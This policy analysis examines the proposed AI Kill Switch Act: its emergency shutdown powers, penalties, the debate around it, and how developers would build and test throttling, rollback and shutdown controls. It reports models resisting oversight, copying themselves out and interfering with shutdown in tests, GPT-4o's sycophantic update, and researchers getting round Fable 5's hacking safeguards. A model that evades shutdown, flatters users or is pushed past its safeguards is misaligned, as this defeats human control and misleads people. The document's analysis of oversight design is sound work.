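A company would have 15 days to report a covered incident after learning of it. That is reasonable for a careful account of what went wrong but too slow to inform an emergency decision. The Secretary might hear of an incident sooner from a victim or the press, and could subpoena documents and testimony. A short initial notice within hours, followed by a full report, would suit the emergency power better.

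Before issuing an order, the Secretary would have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. The order must be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident. The company must then preserve the model's weights and telemetry (its automatic operating records), notify users and operators as far as practicable, and confirm that it has carried out the order. The department would have to verify this and send Congress a report, but the draft sets no deadline for the report.

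If the Secretary orders a model offline at noon on a Monday, the company has until noon on Wednesday to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the model stays off in the meantime. The Secretary then has five days to respond. If the company petitions at the last moment and the Secretary doesn't reply, the petition fails automatically at noon the following Monday. By then the model has been off for a week, and no official other than the Secretary has considered the company's objections.

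The company also has 60 days to ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review the order. The draft sets no deadline for the court's decision. Federal courts can usually pause an agency's order while they review it, and the draft does not remove that power, so a company with a strong case might get its model back quickly.

H.R. 9917 specifies what to preserve but leaves several other practical matters open. The company must preserve records, notify users and confirm compliance "as soon as practicable", but the draft sets no time limit in hours for stopping the model. It also does not require companies to rehearse a shutdown. An order has no expiry date, and the draft does not describe what evidence would end it or who would decide whether the model could return. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) found similar gaps in a survey of forty AI governance instruments from the United States,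 Europe and Asia. Only seven contain binding requirements about stopping a system, and none fully explains how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve and when operation may resume.

The missing rehearsals matter more because of a clause on minor violations. The bill does not count a violation caused by a "technical defect" if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. This makes sense for a faulty log file, but the clause applies to the whole section, including emergency orders. A company that had never tested its shutdown procedure could discover during an emergency that the procedure did not work, and then argue that it had 30 days to fix it. Congress should exclude emergency orders from the clause, which it could do easily.

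### The fines in proportion

A company that breaks the rules could face a civil penalty of up to $2 million a day, or up to $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions. The department would first have to give notice and the opportunity for a hearing, and weigh the company's culpability, good faith and previous record. The draft does not make developers legally responsible for harm that their software causes, although FOX 13 Seattle's *Tech leaders, lawmakers push for 'kill switch'* (2026) says it does. A company that kept every required control and obeyed every order would owe no penalty under the draft, even if its model caused harm.

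The higher fine, up to $20 million a day, would be severe for the smallest company that the bill could cover. Revenue of $500 million a year is about $1.4 million a day, so one day's maximum fine would take more than two weeks' revenue. The same fine would matter little to a very large developer. If its annual revenue were $65 billion, for example, or about $178 million a day, the fine would take less than three hours' revenue.

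If one model brought in more than about a ninth of that revenue, switching it off would cost the company more in sales each day than the maximum fine. The incentive to disobey would be smaller than this comparison suggests, because the company would save the high cost of running the model while it was off. Still, the fine alone would be a weak deterrent for a company of this size. The bill's more serious sanction is probably a civil action by the Attorney General in federal district court. The court could order the company to comply, and executives who defied the order would risk being held in contempt.

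### The sponsors' case

Lieu argues that AI is moving from answering questions to taking actions, such as making financial transactions or controlling transport systems, and that people therefore need a reliable way to stop it. He also argues that the government needs clear authority and a settled process. In June the Commerce Department had to use an export law to restrict Anthropic's models, an approach Lieu's office called awkward. Moran, who had already introduced a bill on reporting AI incidents, says human control is an achievable policy that lets the technology keep advancing.

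Most of the groups that endorsed the bill campaign on AI safety: the AI Policy Network, the Alliance for Secure AI, Americans for Responsible Innovation and ControlAI. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, another such group, pointed to controlled tests in which advanced models tried to disable their own oversight and copy themselves to outside servers. Connor Leahy of ControlAI called the bill a step in the right direction but said more work is needed on the risk of human extinction. No AI company is listed as a supporter.

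Perez offers some evidence for combining a technical duty with a legal power. He had two language models classify some 1,400 incidents of AI harm, and kept 1,213. In roughly 80% of these, nobody stopped the system. Where a stop had been possible, the missing element was mostly technical capacity for agents, and mostly legal or institutional for informational, economic and societal harms. The findings depend on language models' judgements about what people could have done, and many of the incidents probably involved much smaller systems than the bill covers. But they suggest that an order to stop a system would often fail without the technical capability, as would a capability that nobody has authority to use.

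The sponsors also cite an AI Policy Institute poll in which 86% of voters supported a guaranteed shutdown capability, but their press release does not include the question's wording. It is easy to support requiring an off switch for a dangerous machine when the question mentions no drawbacks, so the poll shows that the idea is popular but not that voters have considered this bill.

### The objections

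Adam Thierer is the bill's most prominent critic. In an interview for Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), he warned that a federal standard could become "a sort of false baseline of safety". Companies that might otherwise have competed to be safer would do only what the government required. This could happen if CISA's rules merely required a company to declare that it had the four abilities. But the Secretary would have to reissue the rules every year, so the standard could rise with the technology. Customers can also demand more than the law requires. Mark Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, argues that developers who can monitor and shut down their agents will win business that their competitors can't. Competition also works poorly for a control that customers never see operating, and there is currently no federal minimum.

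*Reason* called the bill a knee-jerk reaction to a single incident, but the July date on the draft makes it unlikely that the bill originated that way.

Thierer's worry about misuse is harder to answer. He called a government kill switch over any communications technology "an extraordinarily dangerous capability if it's abused" and raised free speech concerns under the First Amendment. Critics raised similar concerns in 2010 about a proposed "internet kill switch", which its backers abandoned partly for that reason. Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, told FOX 13 that the companies should control the switch and that no government should. The AI Kill Switch Act leaves the controls with the companies, and the Secretary could only order them to act. An order would require a covered incident and consultation with two other officials. It would also have to be proportionate, and a court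 could review it.

Those limits are only as strong as the definition of an incident. An administration that disliked a company could probably find a case of its model pursuing an unintended goal, since ordinary software agents often do this. The administration would then have to defend the order as proportionate, but the model would stay off during the dispute. Making orders expire after perhaps two weeks unless a court approved an extension would reduce this danger without slowing the first response.

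Foreign governments already worry about misuse. Politico noted that Secretary of State Marco Rubio had asked American diplomats to rebut talk of a "kill switch" on US technology after the White House abruptly restricted new models. A statute would confirm that such a power exists, and foreign customers would learn when the United States could use it, which they do not know now.

A shutdown could also harm people who had nothing to do with the incident. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) raised the problem of continuity for businesses that depend on a model. If a hospital used the model to sort incoming scans, an order could delay treatment within minutes. The bill addresses this through graduated measures, particularly the transfer of dependent operations to a backup or an earlier version, and through a duty to notify users. However, the Secretary is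 required to consider disruption to critical infrastructure only when writing the rules. Under the draft, an emergency order must be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident, but the draft does not mention the damage the order itself might do. Adding this damage to the proportionality test would be a small change, and it would help the department choose a narrow suspension over a full shutdown.

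Thierer also doubts the department's competence, and thinks it "very unlikely" that the government could use such a law quickly enough to deal with a cyber intrusion. He may well be right about the first hours of an attack, when only the company or the victim is likely to know what is happening. But the company would not have to wait for an order. The standing duty would ensure that it had working controls, and the order would matter mainly if the company refused to use them or did not believe there was a problem. The Secretary could also draw on expertise at CAISI and in the intelligence agencies. However, CISA would have only 90 days to define the companies, the technology and the required controls.

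Thierer says the bill could also put American developers at a disadvantage, because American law does not govern Chinese systems. The draft does not limit its duties to American companies, so it might cover a foreign developer that met its tests, though enforcing an order abroad would be difficult. Beall predicts the opposite effect, arguing that cars can go fast because they have brakes. Who is right depends largely on how much the required controls would cost, and neither man offers figures.

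### What the companies want

Anthropic did not immediately comment on the bill, according to Mandiner's *Kikapcsolási jogot adnának az amerikai kormánynak a mesterséges intelligencia fölött* (2026), a Hungarian news report. A month earlier, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark had told the BBC that the company wanted more government involvement in overseeing AI and the ability to apply the brakes.

Anthropic's later proposals would have a court decide first. In September, news organisations obtained a draft federal bill that the company had shared with a few congressional offices. Anthony Cimino, who leads its federal affairs team, described the aim in a statement reproduced in the thezvi newsletter's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. The Commerce Department, supported by an independent evaluator's assessment, would ask a federal court to block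 a model that had dangerous capabilities and insufficient safeguards. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Secretary acts first and a court reviews the order later. Anthropic's approach better protects companies against a mistaken or malicious order, but a dangerous model could keep running while lawyers prepared the case.

In October Anthropic and OpenAI sent proposals to California's governor, Gavin Newsom, who had asked state agencies for ideas on further safety measures. The Russian news report *Anthropic и OpenAI предложили разные способы остановки опасных ИИ* (2026) compares them. Anthropic suggested that the state's attorney general should be able to ask a court to temporarily suspend a model's deployment, its use inside the company or its further development once an independent evaluation had confirmed a risk of catastrophic harm. Anthropic also proposed "circuit breakers" that could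 isolate a single agent, a customer, a deployment environment or a whole model.

OpenAI proposed a broader standing duty, under which the law would require developers to build emergency shutdown mechanisms and to use them when a threat arises. H.R. 9917 would also require developers to build the mechanisms, but it would compel a company to use them only after the Secretary's order. OpenAI also wanted to divide the duties among developers, computing providers and the companies that deploy models, according to what each controls, and it acknowledged that open weights limit what a developer can do.

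These proposals show that two of the companies H.R. 9917 would affect most accept some legal power to stop a model, although the proposals concern other laws and do not amount to support for the bill. This is a change from 2024, when a California bill with a shutdown requirement met resistance. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has also endorsed human-controlled switches for halting agents in an emergency, according to FOX 13. Bill Gates, the company's co-founder, thinks a switch is not enough and wants continuous automated monitoring. H.R. 9917 does not directly require monitoring, although a company that never looks for incidents will rarely have a reason to use its shutdown controls.

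### The FRONTIER Act and state law

The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, reached the House on the same day as the AI Kill Switch Act. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, sponsored it with five original cosponsors, including Republican Scott Franklin and Democrat Lori Trahan, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill is much broader than the AI Kill Switch Act and would require developers to publish information about their models, manage severe risks, report incidents and undergo independent audits, with heavier duties for larger companies. A new under secretary of commerce for AI security could license the organisations that carry out the assessments, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

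The FRONTIER Act's emergency power would cover a model's development and internal use as well as its deployment, according to Crowell & Moring. Commerce could therefore intervene before a company had offered the model to anyone else, while H.R. 9917 covers only technology that a company makes available to third parties. However, the published accounts of the FRONTIER Act do not mention a standing duty to maintain shutdown controls, so Commerce might order a suspension that the company had not prepared for. The two bills could complement each other if Congress decided which secretary was in charge.

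The dispute over the FRONTIER Act is mainly about preemption, the power of a federal law to override state laws. As introduced, the bill would bar states from imposing new obligations on developers for risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that it grew out of the Great American AI Act draft, which would have imposed a three-year ban, renewable by Congress, on state rules about how developers build models. In June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against that provision. They feared technology companies would use it in court to strike down state protections.

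Supporters of preemption want to spare developers from having to follow fifty different state laws. According to Broadband Breakfast, Lieu accepts that federal rules may displace state ones if they set a reasonable standard, but he would reject a bill that made the federal standard a ceiling. His own bill contains no general preemption clause, so a state could require faster shutdowns or regular drills on top of the federal duty. The bill would override state law only by exempting non-public information that companies submit to the department from state freedom of information laws. Anthropic's Cimino has said that states should keep an important role in regulating a developer's capacity to shut down a model.

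On 19 November Trahan released an outline that would preempt weaker state laws and keep more protective ones. According to the *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Obernolte had not agreed to her changes by the end of the month, and she may proceed without him.

### Progress in Congress

Lieu told CNBC on 6 August that unauthorised hacks by advanced models made it urgent for Congress to pass the AI Kill Switch Act in 2026 (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). Little happened over the following months. In mid-September the House had one working week left before its midterm election break. Its Republican speaker, Mike Johnson, said that Congress could not rush AI legislation, and President Trump called the claim that AI would destroy the world a "hoax".

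Democrats won majorities in both chambers of the next Congress in the elections on 3 November. On 9 November Lieu told Bloomberg Government that the bill was common sense and that Congress could pass it in the lame-duck session, before the new members took office. On 18 November House Democrats elected him chair of their caucus, their fourth-ranking post. Moran meanwhile became a co-chair of the new cross-party AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to help write AI bills and to advise Congress when an AI system malfunctions.

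By the beginning of December, the House had not voted on the bill. If it does not become law before the Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it lapses, and Lieu would have to introduce it again. He would then have a friendlier House and a leadership post from which to promote it. But the Democratic majorities, at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, are short of the two-thirds needed in each chamber to override a veto. The bill would therefore need either Trump's acceptance or support from many more Republicans like Moran.

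## What a developer would have to build and maintain

H.R. 9917 lists the abilities companies would need to stop a model, but leaves the engineering to them and to CISA's rules. The bill's term "deployment-corrections framework" probably comes from *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a proposal published in September 2023 by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. The proposal adapts the way computer security teams respond to break-ins. It sorts a developer's options into limits on particular users, on how often people can use a model, on its abilities and on what people may use it for, plus shutdown.

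O'Brien and colleagues suggest that developers act on weak evidence when the response is mild, such as filtering some answers, but require much stronger evidence before a shutdown. A developer can also combine options, for example by letting outside auditors fine-tune a model while taking fine-tuning access away from everyone else.

Most of these controls already exist in some commercial form. For the study of inference controls, Ansari checked the May 2026 documentation of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google in detail and Amazon's more briefly. All seven of the study's enforcement mechanisms, including rate limits, tool permissions and an off-switch, got the highest readiness rating, which means only that a major provider runs the underlying technology. The technology might still be too slow in an emergency or fail to satisfy a regulator.

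### Rate and compute limits

A developer enforces a rate limit at the gateway, the system that checks each request before it reaches the model's servers. The gateway counts an account's requests and tokens over the last minute and rejects anything above the allowance, returning an error that the customer's software can recognize as a signal to retry later. Ansari found that Anthropic lets customers on its lowest tier send 50 requests and 30,000 input tokens a minute. On the fourth tier, the limits are 4,000 requests and up to 10 million tokens.

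Developers already enforce these limits for billing and to share out capacity, so lowering them in an emergency means changing a setting, which usually takes seconds or minutes. If Anthropic capped every account at 50 requests a minute, a customer using the full fourth-tier allowance would lose almost 99% of its traffic and the smallest customers would notice nothing. Such a cap would slow large automated systems while sparing most individuals.

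Someone with hundreds of accounts can get round a per-account limit. A compute limit avoids this problem because the developer assigns fewer chips to the model, which caps total use across all accounts, but this slows service for hospitals and spammers alike. O'Brien and colleagues recommend an allowlist, a list of approved customers who keep their access when others lose it. In one of their invented cases, a company that discovers people using its model's agents to destabilise a small country cuts the number of prompts users can send each hour. It exempts customers such as emergency services and lifts the limit several months later.

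Throttling works best against harms that grow with volume, such as a flood of false news stories, and does little to prevent a single dangerous answer, such as a design for a new pathogen. It disrupts agents most, because they make so many requests per task. When developers lift a throttle, they should raise the limits in steps, since thousands of waiting programs may otherwise retry at once and overload the servers.

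### Blocking accounts and patterns of use

To suspend an account, the developer makes the gateway reject its keys. This can also take effect within minutes, but the developer has to know which keys belong to the account and who is behind it. Otherwise the customer can create another key. The developer also needs records that link each request to an account, and these are kept only for a limited time. According to Ansari, OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default and has agreed with some customers to retain none of their data. An investigator who learns of an attack six weeks later may have very little to examine.

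Many people can use a model through one account. If a criminal misuses the AI assistant in a bookkeeping program, the developer may see only requests from the bookkeeping company. Blocking that company's key would also cut off the accountants who use the program legitimately. To block only the criminal, the developer needs the company either to attach a user identifier to each request or to block the criminal on the developer's behalf.

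A developer can sort users only by facts it has recorded. In June 2026, Anthropic could not verify its users' nationality at scale, so an order to exclude foreign nationals led to a shutdown for everyone, according to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026).

Blocking a pattern of use takes more work, because engineers have to write a rule or train a classifier that recognises the behaviour. They also have to test whether it blocks legitimate use. For example, a rule that blocks scans of hospital networks would probably stop the hospitals' own security staff from checking for weaknesses. The developer should record why it blocked each account so that it can quickly restore any it blocked wrongly.

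### Turning off one ability

An agent uses a tool by writing a request in a set format, such as a request to pay invoice 1047, and software outside the model carries it out. A developer can therefore disable tools without changing the model's weights. If the tool runs on the developer's own servers, as a web search often does, the developer can refuse to run it. If the tool runs on the customer's computers, the developer has to remove it from incoming requests or block answers that try to call it.

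The second arrangement is common. Ansari found that OpenAI offers customers a ready-made sandbox, an isolated environment where an agent can run code without affecting other systems. The other three providers mostly advise customers on how to build their own. To stop agents from running code, a developer would need a record of which customers had given its model that ability and where the code ran.

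Removing tools breaks agents but leaves the chat service working. The accountant could still ask which invoices were overdue, though she would have to pay them herself. Removing tools is therefore one of the most useful controls when the danger comes from the model's actions rather than its answers. The developer can restore the tools for a few customers and check the logs before restoring them for everyone.

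O'Brien and colleagues list other abilities a developer could restrict. The developer could reduce how much text the model can consider at once, which would break any application with longer prompts. It could also withdraw versions customers had fine-tuned, or filter answers for malicious code. Retraining a model to remove a dangerous ability takes longer and may fail, because the usual methods steer the model away from an answer without removing the underlying knowledge.

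In an emergency, a developer needs a filter that it runs itself and can change without its customers' help, because it cannot rely on one that customers choose whether to use. Ansari reports that Anthropic runs its own filter on every request, while OpenAI has a free moderation service that customers may call before or after they use a model.

### Going back to an earlier model

When a customer requests a model by name, the router matches the name to a group of servers that hold particular weights. To go back to an earlier version, the developer points the name at servers that hold the older weights. If those servers are already running and have spare capacity, the change can take minutes. If the developer has reassigned their chips to the new model, engineers have to reload the old one in batches while customers continue to use the service, which can take many hours.

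The developer also has to save the old weights together with their filters, settings and system prompts (the standing instructions that a developer places in front of every conversation), because the same weights behave differently when these change. It should check now and then that the old version still starts.

Switching customers to an earlier model will make some of their software work worse or break, since they tune their prompts to one model and may depend on features that the earlier one lacks. The earlier model may also have the same fault as the one withdrawn. In another hypothetical case from O'Brien and colleagues, a company keeps its earlier models offline until it has tested them for the behaviour that made it withdraw the latest one.

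Bringing the new model back amounts to releasing it again. O'Brien and colleagues call for an extremely high bar for doing so if the model has shown that it can cause a catastrophe, ideally with outside auditors and testers involved. Before the re-release, engineers can run the repaired version in "shadow" mode, sending it copies of real requests without showing customers its answers.

### Suspending the model for everyone

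A general suspension also acts at the gateway. Because the weights can stay loaded, the developer can restore access within minutes if the alarm turns out to be false. The developer must block every route to the model, which is difficult because a popular model may be available through an API, a phone app, a website and two cloud platforms, and may also be processing jobs that customers submitted the night before. Fine-tuned versions often have their own names, so a block on the original name might miss them.

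When a developer shuts down a model, everything that depends on it fails at once. In ITPro's *Preparing for an AI 'kill switch'*, Darren Guccione of the security firm Keeper Security says smaller companies are at greater risk because they are likely to rely on the same few models.

O'Brien and colleagues note that Microsoft took down its offensive chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta took down Galactica, a model that made up facts, after three days. These older withdrawals were comparatively easy because hardly anyone had built anything on either model. O'Brien and colleagues worry that companies will become less willing to withdraw a model as more customers depend on it.

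A company can reduce the disruption from cutting off access by leaving approved customers connected, but this is sometimes unsafe. In one of the 2023 cases, hackers are bypassing a model's filters faster than the company can fix them. The company cuts off even approved customers, because the hackers could break into their accounts and continue the attack through those accounts.

### Full shutdown

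A full shutdown has to happen on the servers. Killing the programs that run the model is often not enough, because large computing systems restart failed programs automatically, so engineers have to set the target number of running copies to zero and withdraw the servers' permission to load the weights.

If this fails, other layers are available. NDTV Profit's *AI 'Kill Switch'* lists revoking a model's network privileges, stopping communication between its servers and freezing its computing resources. Cutting the links between servers can stop a model that is split across several of them. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, says in *AI ‘kill switch’ could shut internet* that stopping AI in one building or data centre "could be trivially easy" and might mean just pulling a plug. He is right, but a power cut would also stop other customers' work and might destroy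 unsaved records.

The shutdown commands may take only minutes. Restoring the model takes longer than after a suspension, since engineers have to reload the weights on every server and test the service again. The 2023 proposal also lists decommissioning, in which the developer destroys the model. That should come last, if at all, because investigators couldn't study the model afterward.

### Keeping the controls in working order

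A developer may have all six controls on paper but still be unable to use them when it needs to. It first has to know where the model is running. O'Brien and colleagues recommend recording who uses the model and how, who else holds the weights, and where it runs. The record should include test systems, backup data centres and employees' internal tools. Request logs can't replace this record because, as Ansari points out, cloud records show the region that received a request, not the hardware that processed it.

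**Hosting partners.** O'Brien and colleagues want a developer's contracts to require any partner with access to the weights to carry out the developer's corrections. A useful contract would also set a deadline and name a contact who is available at any hour. The developer could have its own switch on the partner's platform, or the partner's staff could act on a verified message. Either way, the two companies should test the arrangement by timing the suspension of a small trial model. Uptime promises in customer contracts should exclude emergencies, because a developer that has promised to keep its service running 99.9% of the time has a financial reason to restore a dangerous model early.

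**Authority.** One case in *Deployment corrections* begins between one and two in the morning, when a model starts giving answers unrelated to people's questions. An automatic rule suspends access for most users once more than 3% of answers draw complaints. By five o'clock the security team has discovered that someone is tampering with requests. The chief executive and the head of security are asleep, so the team's leader shuts the model down without them, as the company's written plan allows.

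Without that plan, the team would have had to wait or break the rules. O'Brien and colleagues compare this kind of shared authority to the cord that any worker on Toyota's production line can pull to stop it. They also warn that people learn to ignore real alarms when false ones are frequent. A sensible division of authority would let any engineer on duty throttle a model or suspend an account, and require two senior people for a full shutdown, with named deputies for both.

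**Independent access.** Some models have interfered with shutdown instructions in tests, so a control must not depend on the model's cooperation. Engineers should be able to reach the controls through accounts and networks that the model cannot use, even when it works as an agent on the company's own systems. The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* treats as science fiction a scenario in which an AI changes its servers' passwords and locks out its operators. A developer needs a separate way in even if it considers that scenario far-fetched, because an ordinary network failure can also lock engineers out.

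The opposite danger is that unauthorized people gain control of the shutdown mechanism. A commentary in CyberScoop compares a compulsory kill switch to the Clipper Chip, a 1993 encryption device with built-in government access, in which researchers found a serious flaw a year later. The commentary concedes that the analogy has limits, since the chip exposed private messages. Someone who stole the controls of a kill switch could still take down a service that hospitals use. But developers already have administrative access that lets them stop their models, and attackers already have a reason to steal it. Requiring two people to approve a shutdown and sending an alert at every attempt would reduce the risk. The risk would be much greater if the government or anyone else outside the company held a key, which H.R. 9917 does not require.

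A good shutdown drill would resemble those in automated trading, in that partners would take part and the response would be timed. The company could hold it at a quiet hour with the usual decision-maker unavailable, and should practise restoring the model as well as stopping it. A drill is likely to reveal mundane problems that can ruin an emergency response, such as an expired password or a partner's contact who has left the company.

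Customers who cannot tolerate an interruption need a fallback. O'Brien and colleagues suggest an earlier model, ordinary software or human staff, and would require a fallback in contracts. For example, a hospital that uses a model to sort scans should know in advance who will sort them by hand if the model is suspended. The developer should also know which customers need fallbacks, so that it can phone them before emailing everyone else.

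**Records and proof.** Before making any irreversible change, the developer should stop automatically deleting old logs and copy the weights, settings and logs to a place where the people running the model can't alter them. To show that the model is shut down, the developer can confirm that requests from outside accounts fail on every platform, then produce records showing that no server is running the model. Each partner should provide the same evidence.

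All of this still relies on the company's honesty. Some chips can certify cryptographically which program they are running, but according to Ansari no major provider yet offers this for requests to its models. Such a certificate would also cover only one machine, so it could not show that no other machine was running the same weights.

Nobody seems to have published an estimate of what this work would cost. Nikki Bhargava, a partner at the law firm Reed Smith, called it "costly and burdensome" in TechTarget's *AI Kill Switch Act raises questions for CIOs*, and pointed out that some existing technology was built without this capability. Much of the cost would probably come from the inventory, the partner arrangements and the drills, because the large developers already have most of the individual controls.

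### How long a stop takes

The delay between the start of a fault and the end of inference has four parts:

total delay = detection + decision + propagation + time for running tasks to end

The detection stage ends when the company confirms the fault, and the decision stage ends when someone orders the model to stop. Propagation is the time the order takes to reach every server. Agents may then need time to finish or save their work.

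In an invented example, a developer offers a model on its own service and through two hosting partners. The three platforms together handle 10,000 requests a minute. Partner A has a tested procedure for suspending the model, while Partner B has to find an engineer who can do it by hand. In the throttled version, the engineer on duty orders traffic cut to a tenth of its normal level as soon as the team confirms the fault, while executives are still deciding whether to suspend the model. The throttle takes as long to reach each platform as the suspension does. For simplicity, the example assumes that traffic continues at its current level until the running tasks end.

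| | Developer's service | Partner A | Partner B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests per minute | 6,000 | 2,500 | 1,500 |
| Detection | 3 h | 3 h | 3 h |
| Decision | 2 h | 2 h | 2 h |
| Propagation | 10 min | 45 min | 3 h |
| Running tasks end | 30 min | 30 min | 30 min |
| **Total delay** | **5 h 40 min** | **6 h 15 min** | **8 h 30 min** |
| Requests after detection, no throttling | 960,000 | 487,500 | 495,000 |
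| Requests after detection, with throttling | 150,000 | 150,000 | 292,500 |

Partner B is the last to stop the model, nearly three hours after the developer's own service. Throttling reduces the number of requests after detection by roughly 70%, from about 1.94 million to 590,000, but doesn't make the final shutdown any earlier. Partner B handles only 15% of normal traffic but accounts for half of the remaining requests because its throttle takes effect so late. If Partner B could make changes in 10 minutes, as the developer can, total requests after detection would fall to about 340,000 and the model would stop everywhere within 6 hours and 15 minutes.

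Neither improvement helps with the first three hours, when the model handles 1.8 million requests before anyone has confirmed the fault. If those requests are included, throttling reduces the total by only 36%. Once throttling is in place, each extra minute of deliberation adds 1,000 requests, compared with 10,000 for each extra minute of detection. So a company that can throttle quickly has time to consider a full suspension carefully, and should probably spend any additional money on monitoring.

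### What companies already do

OpenAI's withdrawal of a ChatGPT update in April 2025 gives real figures for most of the formula. The update made GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, too eager to please. It flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI gave a fuller account in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday its staff were sure something was wrong, and late that night they changed the system prompt to reduce the problem. On Monday they started returning everyone to the previous version, which took around 24 hours. Detection therefore took about three days from the first release, the decision took less than a day, and propagation took about another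 day.

The slow rollback was partly deliberate, since OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new faults, so it doesn't show how fast the company could have acted if lives had been at stake. Like throttling in the invented example, the Sunday night change to the system prompt reduced the harm while engineers prepared the full correction. But a system prompt only works if the model follows it. Relying on one was acceptable for flattery but would be a poor choice for a model already ignoring its instructions.

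OpenAI was slow to detect the problem because its tests had looked good. Users in a small trial liked the update, and no test before launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway, a decision it later said was wrong. The improvements it then announced were to testing and communication, not to the speed of a rollback.

Companies have good commercial reasons to remove a model that annoys or harms their customers, and no law forced OpenAI to act. Companies also publish some rules for removing customers. Ansari cites Anthropic's usage policy, under which its safeguards team can throttle, suspend and finally terminate an account. For whole models, Ansari mainly cites ordinary retirement procedures, in which companies such as OpenAI warn customers by email and give them time to move.

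This evidence shows that developers can quickly cut off one customer or slowly withdraw a model. It provides little evidence about quickly withdrawing a model from everyone, which is the hard case and the main subject of H.R. 9917. The study still gives the off-switch its highest readiness rating, which seems generous for an emergency stop. The parts exist, but the published documents that Ansari cites don't show that anyone has put them together and tested them.

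Bhargava told TechTarget that companies are already asking AI vendors for something like a kill switch in their contracts. Large companies don't always know when a supplier has turned on an AI feature in software they use, and they can't shut down a system that runs on the supplier's servers. A contract can give a customer the right to stop its own use of a model, but it doesn't oblige anyone to stop the model for other people.

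### What the developer cannot reach

An agent that the gateway cuts off may leave a task half finished. If the accountant's assistant has paid 40 of 100 invoices and recorded none of them, an immediate stop could lead her to pay those 40 twice. The developer could avoid this by giving running agents half an hour to save their work, but should not do so when the tasks themselves are the danger. Any program the agent has already started on another computer will keep running without the model.

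The software that connects a model to its tools and memory, often called a harness, is hard for a developer to shut down. Thinh Nguyen, a law professor at the University of Florida, says in *AI ‘kill switch’ could shut internet* that a harness may be only 20 to 30 lines of code and can run anywhere on the internet. If every American company cut off its access to their models, it could still use a Chinese one. This matters most when an agent's owner wants to keep it running, whereas most owners of business agents would gladly stop them.

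Those owners can also take away the agent's passwords and keys. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reports that MuleSoft, part of the software company Salesforce, sells a product called Agent Kill Switch that can halt one request, a session, an agent or a company's entire account. The product blocks the credentials that the agent needs to do its work. An agent that has lost access to the company's bank account can't pay an invoice, whichever model it uses. MuleSoft claims that the block holds even if the agent tries to evade it, but MuleSoft is describing its own product.

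If someone steals the weights, the developer will probably have no control over the copy, but the cloud companies might. O'Brien and colleagues note that most large-scale AI runs in data centres belonging to cloud companies, which know who rents their chips. They propose a direct line between these companies and the police, so that investigators could trace a harmful model to its host and have it stopped. This could work against a criminal who rents a thousand chips, but it would do much less against a hostile government or a thief with private servers. It would also be less effective against a copy run on one of the networks that now divide a single request among many strangers' computers in different countries.

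The same limits apply to open-weight models, which O'Brien and colleagues leave out of their proposal. Developers can't reliably control such a model once they publish it, so O'Brien and colleagues recommend exploring other ways to give researchers access. A published or leaked model can also endanger closed ones. In the 2023 case about hackers and filters, the hackers use another company's leaked model to develop their attacks.

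In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, suggested building the control into chips, which would run only with a valid "operating license", according to Axios. Whoever issued the licences could stop a model without the help of the person running it, even if the weights were stolen or open. Existing chips would not have the feature, so the scheme would take years to have much effect. It would also give the issuer power over all other computing on those chips, a far greater power than H.R. 9917 would give the Secretary of Homeland Security.

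## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026

In June 2026, six weeks before the AI Kill Switch Act reached the House, the Commerce Department used export law to restrict two Anthropic models that customers were already using. The order barred only foreign nationals from using the models, but Anthropic switched both off for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's client note *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier AI model.

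### Eighteen days

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that defend software and infrastructure. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public, with classifiers that block requests for help with hacking.

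In the weeks before the launch, Anthropic, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers had spent thousands of hours in total trying to break Fable's safeguards. This was voluntary testing of the kind described earlier. None of them found a "universal jailbreak", a method of prompting that unlocks a wide range of blocked abilities.

Researchers at Amazon then found a narrower way around the safeguards. They prompted Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities, which are flaws an attacker could use to break into a system. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

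After the government learned of Amazon's report, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter, which arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June. It required the company to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world. This included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of Bloomberg's report on the letter. Within hours Anthropic disabled both models for all customers but kept its other models running.

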